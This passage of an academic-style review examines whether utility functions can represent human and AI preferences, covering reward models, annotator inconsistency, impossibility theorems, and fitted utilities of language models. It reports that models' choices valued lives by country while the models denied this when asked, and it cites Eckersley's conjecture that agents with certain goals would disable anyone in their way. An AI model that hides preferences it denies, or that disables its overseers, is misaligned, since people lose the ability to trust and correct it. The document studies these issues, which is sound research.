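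If the hidden influences add the same kind of random variation to every option, the scores do rank the options by average utility. This condition roughly holds when people agree but are sometimes careless, and it fails when a minority has much more at stake. In the paper's example, students rate a chatbot that gives advice about applying to college. Most of them come from well-off families and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. The majority save a little time, but the others may lose their chance of going to college. But a method that gave full weight to strong feelings would let a few fanatics outvote everybody else, as the paper acknowledges.

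Hidden context can also come from the instructions people receive. Siththaranjan and colleagues used comparisons published by the AI company Anthropic. Some people had judged which of two answers was more helpful, and others had judged which was less harmful. The researchers trained reward models on each set of judgments and on both together. They then tested the models on trick questions meant to get a chatbot to say something harmful, and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

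| Comparisons used in training | Scored the harmful answer higher | Agreed with people about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on both had learned one scale for two different questions, so helpfulness could offset harm in an answer's score. When the researchers had a model learn a range of possible scores for each answer, they could see from the ranges that something was missing from the mixed data. Judging each answer by the low end of its range cut the figure from 25.1 per cent to 13.4 per cent, but slightly reduced agreement about helpfulness.

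The proofs apply to one person as well as to a crowd. If the nurse ranks the three answers in the order A, B, C on six days out of ten and B, C, A on the other four, her comparisons will look the same as the crowd's. She may have a valid utility function each day, but the fitted scores will match none of them.

### Ethical requirements that form a circle

Some cycles come from principles that people hold firmly, rather than from changes of mind. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) discusses an example by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, who proved that no ranking of populations can meet all of these requirements:

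- Some population in which everyone has an excellent life is at least as good as any population, however large, in which lives are barely worth living.
- Making everyone better off and adding more people whose lives are worth living doesn't make a population worse.
- If a few people have excellent lives and enough others have poor ones, it is at least as good for everyone to have the same life, slightly better than the poor ones.
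- If two populations are the same size and everyone in each is equally well off, the one with the better lives is better.

Suppose that each person in the population from the first requirement has a welfare of 100. If we raise them all to 101 and add a huge number of people at 1, the result is no worse, by the second requirement. By the third, it is at least as good for everyone to be at 2 instead, and by the fourth, it is better still for everyone to be at 3. But lives at 3 are barely worth living, so by the first requirement the original population is at least as good as this one. These comparisons form a circle, so a utility function for populations must break at least one of the requirements.

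Eckersley argues that learning from people doesn't avoid the problem. People who accept the four requirements will follow them when they compare populations, so their comparisons will form the same circle. A reward model trained on those comparisons still has to give each population a single score.

His alternative is to let the system be uncertain. Suppose it gives a probability to each possible ranking. No ranking can go in a circle, so every one of them breaks at least one requirement. If there are n requirements in the circle, then

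P(breaking the first) + … + P(breaking the nth) ≥ 1,

and at least one of these chances must be 1/n or more. With four requirements, the system can have a 25 per cent chance of breaking each, or a smaller chance of breaking some and a larger chance of breaking others, but it can't get them all below 25 per cent.

Eckersley also considers rankings that let the system treat two populations as impossible to compare. He proves that the system must leave at least two of the requirements open. If it left open only the comparison between the population at 3 and the original one, the other three steps would still imply that the population at 3 is better, which would violate the first requirement.

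An uncertain system still needs a way to choose. Eckersley suggests it could ask a person, look for a clearly better option, or choose at random among options that are likely enough to be best. Some obvious rules fail. If the system averaged the possible utility functions, it would again have a single utility function and would certainly violate a requirement. If it moved to another population whenever the move was probably an improvement, it could cycle through the same populations forever, because each step in the cycle can have a 75 per cent chance of being an improvement.

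A defender of the utility view can answer that one of the requirements must be false. Some philosophers, for example, accept that a large enough population of lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one of excellent lives. Eckersley replies that it would be irresponsible for designers to choose which requirement to give up while people disagree so much about it. That is a good reason for caution in systems that allocate medical care or control weapons, two of his examples. But it doesn't show that no correct ranking exists, and he says the approach with probabilities is compatible with one existing.

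His paper is subtitled "why your AGI should not have a utility function", where AGI means artificial general intelligence. The theorems support a narrower claim, because they concern objectives for whole populations. The nurse can have a utility function for jobs even if nobody can have an acceptable one for populations. The theorems apply to her only if she has views about which populations are better and those views include all the requirements in some circle.

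Eckersley also thinks that certainty itself is dangerous. He conjectures that powerful agents whose objectives are open-ended and certain will nearly always try to disable anyone who might get in their way, and that agents with uncertain objectives will try to disable only those who threaten many different goals. He doesn't prove either claim, and neither follows from the 1/n bound, which holds regardless of what a system does with its uncertainty.

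## AI systems trained on preferences: what is observed and what each position recommends

Eckersley's warning about utility functions matters only if developers build systems that maximise them. Much of the published research assumes they will. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers about aligning AI with human values. Of these, 87 per cent used utility maximisation, explicitly or implicitly, and 82 per cent used preferences to represent values, but 79 per cent did not define "values".

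The way Smart and colleagues chose papers probably raised the first two figures. They started with four influential papers and collected papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. All four were about language assistants or training on human comparisons, so papers that build on them are likely to use comparisons too.

The readers also had to make difficult judgements. Two readers agreed on whether a paper used utility maximisation 84 per cent of the time, but if each had said yes to 87 per cent of the papers at random, they would have agreed on 77 per cent of them. A statistic called kappa corrects for chance agreement. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa was 0.37 for utility maximisation, 0.47 for preferences and 0.22 for whether a paper defined values.

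Even if the figures are right, they describe researchers' methods more than their beliefs about people. A developer can train a chatbot to get high scores without believing that anyone's values can be reduced to a score.

### What annotators' judgements look like

The scores come from annotators, people who compare or rate a chatbot's answers. OpenAI reported in 2022 that its annotators agreed with each other only about 73 per cent of the time. If each of them had the same chance of picking the majority's answer, that chance would be about 84 per cent, since 0.84² + 0.16² is roughly 0.73. So even a reward model that always predicted the majority's answer would disagree with an individual annotator about one time in six. Such disagreement among annotators may help to explain why even the best of Siththaranjan and colleagues' reward models, which were trained on other data, often disagreed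 with people about helpfulness. A reward model's poor fit to individual judgements doesn't show that each annotator lacks a utility function.

Individual annotators are also inconsistent. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched the PRISM dataset for cases in which one person had scored two nearly identical exchanges with a chatbot. PRISM covers 1,500 people from 75 countries, according to *Hidden Consensus* (2026). In 20 per cent of 683 such cases, the two scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator scored the same polite reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100.

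In a second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs that meant the same thing in different words. A person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71 per cent of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17 per cent. One person gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. The paper's main figure for this dataset, 36 per cent inconsistent, is harder to interpret because four of the seven pairs used to calculate it differed in meaning and deserved different ratings.

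Ghafouri and colleagues think many of these answers don't express preferences, because some people have no opinion and answer to be cooperative, while others make up an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. That would support the stronger complexity view, since there would be nothing for a utility function to represent. However, a person's scores can change without their ranking changing. Someone who scores an answer 87 one day and 54 another may be using the scale differently and still rank that answer above the same alternatives both times.

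The inconsistency affects what a system would learn. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6 per cent of requests. The more consistent half of the annotators also rated requests 13 points more harmful on average. The limits of the scale could explain part of this difference, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

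There is less evidence about cycles. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example in which every annotator is consistent but the majority preferences form a cycle. Some annotators rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, some rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. If less than half of the annotators share any one ranking, most prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. No reward model can represent these majority preferences, although a utility function can represent each annotator's ranking.

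The example shows that cycles are possible, not that they are common. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes how one team built a reward model, calls human preferences "often intransitive" but treats a model without cycles as a workable approximation. The team looks for labels that form cycles and corrects them or gives them less weight. This is sensible engineering, but a good fit to the cleaned data can't show that people's preferences were transitive to begin with. Some cycles also matter little in practice. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) points out that one answer can beat all the others even when the others form a cycle, and a chatbot could then give the winning answer.

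### When a language model stands in for the annotator

Smart and colleagues found that researchers increasingly replace human annotators with language models, partly because people are slow and expensive. If the models' choices were more consistent than people's, it would be easier to fit a utility function to them, but that function might not represent any person's preferences.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six language models descriptions of people's tastes and asked what each person would pay for particular flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay at most $400 for one room and $300 for another, and both cost $250. To be consistent, it should also estimate that the first room could cost $100 more before the traveller stopped preferring it.

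Depending on the model, the answers differed by too much to be chance in 42 to 88 per cent of checks. In 2 to 13 per cent of checks, the two ways of asking favoured opposite options. Even the best-fitting utility function was typically wrong by 2 to 6 per cent of the price for flights and apartments, and by 19 to 45 per cent for hotel rooms. Ford and colleagues didn't put the same questions to people, who might have done no better. But a developer who relies on a model's estimates would sometimes serve the traveller differently just because of how the software asked.

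### Fitting a utility function to a language model

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied what language models themselves prefer. They gave 23 models choices between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a ceramic mug or physicists discovering a new particle. A model had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question 20 times, reversing the order of the options half the time, and recorded how often the model picked each outcome.

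They then fitted a utility function in which each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for wavering. The predicted chance that a model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal curve. If x's average is 1 higher than y's and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick x about 84 per cent of the time. This resembles the Bradley–Terry model, except that some outcomes can be harder to judge than others.

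The fitted function predicted 92.0 per cent of the choices by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, that the researchers had not used to fit it, compared with 50.3 per cent for a simulated model that answered at random. The fit improved as models became larger and more capable, and the largest models had cyclic preferences over fewer than 1 per cent of sets of three outcomes. Larger models also valued lotteries closer to their expected utility. Some of the preferences were disturbing. The models' choices implied that lives in some countries were worth more than lives in others, although the models denied this when the researchers asked directly.

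Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, reproduced the basic finding with seven newer models and narrower lists of outcomes, so the result doesn't depend on one generation of models. The fitted functions predicted 94.4 per cent of choices on average.

The 92 per cent figure is less precise than it sounds. Suppose a function only sorted the 500 outcomes into six equal groups, from best to worst, and guessed at random between outcomes in the same group. If the model always picked the outcome from the better group, this function would also predict 92 per cent of its choices. A good fit over such varied outcomes may therefore be weak evidence of how well a function predicts close comparisons.

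### Stronger outcomes, other answers and rewards

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used closer comparisons. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each. A model should pick an outcome at least as often when the outcome gets better, just as a nurse who prefers her nearby job to the faraway one should also prefer the nearby job with a raise over the faraway one. They compared each series of seven versions with 30 other outcomes, and counted a series as a failure if the model picked any version less often than the next weaker one.

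On average, only 59.5 per cent of the series passed. The models nearly always identified the better of two versions when shown both side by side, so they could tell the order but didn't apply it elsewhere. Larger models didn't reliably do better. GPT-5.4 passed 41 per cent of the time and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini 54 per cent. Letting the models reason before answering raised these rates to 59 and 74 per cent.

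The test is strict, since a fall from 50 to 48 per cent anywhere in the series counts as a failure. By a less strict measure, most series rose almost steadily. The two studies are therefore compatible. A utility function roughly describes what these models choose, but it is wrong about many of the closer choices, where it is most useful.

Forcing a model to answer "A" or "B" also hides any gaps in its preferences, as it did with Tversky's gamblers. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare values such as truthfulness and privacy, and let them answer "equal" or "depends". The models gave one of these answers between 48 and 100 per cent of the time. Abstract values are harder to rank than mugs and money, so the rate might be lower for the outcomes Mazeika and colleagues used. But their evidence for completeness was that larger models choose more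 decisively, and a model may choose decisively merely because it has no other way to answer.

Mahajan and colleagues also cite research that found forced choices are very sensitive to framing. Mazeika and colleagues partly guarded against this by reversing the order of the options. That removes a bias towards the first option, but it can't show that a model would choose the same way if the question were asked in another form.

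Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models' preferences affect anything besides their choices. They asked models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. They told each model that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would pay for an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other models, which were not told about the reward, then judged the work. The work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, close to chance. In a separate test, the reward stayed the same, but one version of the instructions also urged the model to do its best. The work from that version won 76.8 per cent of the time, so the models had room to improve.

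This counts against the fitted utilities being goals that drive everything a model does, but it doesn't show that the models have no preferences. The nurse would rather work near her parent, but she wouldn't treat patients worse in the city. A chatbot trained to do good work for everyone might behave the same way.

### Why this says little about people

Smart and colleagues doubt that Mazeika and colleagues' finding is surprising, because developers train these models with methods that assume a utility function. One of Ajayi and colleagues' results is consistent with this view. A version of the model GLM-4.5 that had learned only to predict text passed 10 per cent of the series, while the finished version passed 71 or 80 per cent, depending on whether it reasoned first. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers had to infer the unfinished version's preferences from the probabilities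 it gave to each answer. Still, it suggests that some of the coherence comes from the later training and so reflects the developers' method at least as much as human preferences.

Mazeika and colleagues also did not ask people the same questions. A person answering thousands of comparisons would get tired, remember her earlier answers and perhaps change her mind. A language model usually answers each question with no memory of the others. A model trained on the writing of millions of people needn't resemble any one of them. Its preferences could be more orderly than theirs, just as the average of many shaky drawings of a circle can be rounder than any of the drawings.

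The finding shows that a system can rank mugs, money, scientific discoveries and human lives together with few preference cycles. This answers one objection to the utility view, that such varied values can't fit on one scale. It doesn't show whether people rank them this way or should, and the ranking of lives by country is a reason to worry about systems that do.

### Norms suited to a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend that developers stop treating preferences as the target and instead design each AI system to follow norms suited to its role. They propose that the people affected by the system negotiate and agree on these norms. A system that assigns hospital shifts would have different norms from one that gives careers advice. A general assistant should aim to be a good assistant, even when its user would rate a different response higher.

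Suppose the nurse asks a chatbot whether to take the faraway job. A chatbot trained to match her preferences would try to predict which advice she would like best. One that followed an adviser's norms would tell her the truth about the job, ask about her parent and leave the decision to her. It wouldn't need to know how many pounds a visit is worth to her, so it would avoid the comparison that Raz and Anderson object to. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the preference-based approach mainly because preferences are incomplete, change over time and depend on reasons, but their proposal also suits people who hold the moral objection. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still accept learning from rewards for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values against one another.

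The main objection is that norms conflict too. An adviser should be honest and kind, but sometimes can't be both. If the system resolves such conflicts consistently, its decisions will form a ranking that a utility function can describe. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could accept this, because the function would describe how the system does its job, not what the nurse values. It is harder to say who counts as affected and what happens when those people disagree. A hospital's patients, nurses and managers may want different norms for assigning shifts, and someone will have to weigh their claims. The proposal therefore leaves much of the difficulty to politics rather than the machine, which may be appropriate.

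### Partial objectives and questions

People who hold the complexity view would naturally recommend giving a system an uncertain or partial objective and having it ask a person when the objective doesn't determine what to do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list several ways to write down such objectives. One gives each option a range instead of a single number. Another records conditional preferences, such as wanting a car only if one lives far from work.

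The nurse's two utility functions show how this might work. Both rank the same job best and the same job worst, so a system could recommend the best job and rule out the worst without asking her. It would ask her about S and M, because the functions rank them differently.

If the system stored only ranges, it would have 0.5 to 0.7 for the nearby job and 0.55 to 0.75 for the same job with a small raise. Because these ranges overlap, it might ask her whether she would like a raise. If it kept both functions, it wouldn't need to ask, because each function ranks the job with the raise higher.

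Asking her works well if she has a preference that the system has no record of. If she has no preference, her answer may depend on the wording, as the ratings of the reactor requests did. The system would then record a preference that its own question had created. Developers could check by asking again in other words, but this takes time, and people won't put up with many repeated questions.

A system that declines to choose whenever human preferences don't rank the options may also be of little use. When Mahajan and colleagues let models answer "equal" or "depends" in detailed moral dilemmas, some small models from the French company Mistral gave one of those answers almost every time. A nurse who wants advice would learn nothing from such a model. Developers therefore need a rule for when the system should stop asking and act, and the partial objective doesn't provide one. Eckersley suggests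 one such rule, choosing at random among acceptable options, but few people would want it used for decisions about their families.

### One function from many partial preferences

Supporters of the utility view would rather combine a person's preferences in advance. Stuart Armstrong, who with Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't separate values from mistakes, set out a plan for this in *Research Agenda v0.9*, a 2019 LessWrong post. He starts with partial preferences, which are a person's mental comparisons between situations that differ in only a few respects. The nurse may think that seeing her parent daily is better than monthly, without considering pay. At another moment she may think that a higher salary is better than a lower one, without considering her parent.

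A system would collect many such comparisons and note how strongly she holds each. It would also collect her preferences about her own preferences, such as a wish to care less about money, use them to adjust the weights, and combine everything into one utility function. Because the plan uses what goes on in her mind as well as her choices, it makes the kind of assumption that Armstrong himself proved necessary. He wants a function good enough that a powerful system could act on it without disaster, and he doesn't claim that it would be the only correct one.

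The main objection is that the method of combining partial preferences can decide the answer. Suppose the nurse's preference about her parent favours staying, while her preferences about pay, housing and promotion favour leaving. If each counts equally, the function ranks leaving higher. If the first has a strength of 5 and the others have strengths of 2, 1 and 1, it ranks staying higher. Someone must choose between these methods and decide whether "housing" and "pay" are two preferences or one. Her preferences about her preferences may help, but they can also be partial and conflicting.

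Armstrong's best defence is that a powerful system will act in some way whatever its designers do, so a careful compromise is better than an accidental one. This is a good reason to make the compromise deliberately, but it doesn't show that the resulting function represents preferences she already had. Raz would also object that the function puts her parent and her salary on one scale.

Mazeika and colleagues tried a cruder version for whole populations. They used a language model to simulate an assembly of American citizens, based on census data, and trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to choose as the assembly did. Its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. This shows that developers can change the preferences a model expresses. But no citizens took part, so the method has the same weakness as others that use models in place of people.

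### What laboratories do now

The large AI companies combine these approaches. They still train on comparisons, sometimes through a reward model and sometimes with direct preference optimisation, which learns from the same kind of data without a separate reward model. They have also published documents on how their models should behave.

In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, a language model compares pairs of answers using written principles, and the results replace some human comparisons in training. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its model, Claude, sets a few absolute limits, such as never helping anyone build weapons capable of mass casualties. Otherwise, Claude is meant to weigh considerations with judgement. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks sources of instructions, so that the company's rules override those of businesses that use its models, and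 those businesses' rules override users' requests.

Both documents set priorities like those of the nurse who always puts time with her parent before pay. No gain in helpfulness, however large, justifies crossing an absolute limit. In this respect the companies have moved away from a single scale and towards norms for a role, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend. But the companies, rather than everyone affected, decide what the documents say. And when a system turns the written principles into comparisons and trains on those comparisons, the principles can end up as a single score again, so that a large enough gain in helpfulness may outweigh a breach.

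The documents also leave conflicts between principles unresolved. Mahajan and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which researchers gave models cases where published principles conflict. The researchers found contradictions and ambiguities in the specifications, and models trained on the same specification sometimes behaved differently. When the text doesn't settle a case, the outcome depends on annotators and training methods, often without anyone noticing.

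Writing a fuller ranking of values may not solve this. Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own ranking of 16 values in its instructions and then gave it moral dilemmas. This rarely made the models' choices match the ranking better, and Claude models matched it less well than before. Companies also train their models on such documents, which may work better than instructions alone. But a model can't tell from a list that ranks honesty above kindness how much kindness would justify a small lie, so a model that has to answer the nurse must decide that case by case.
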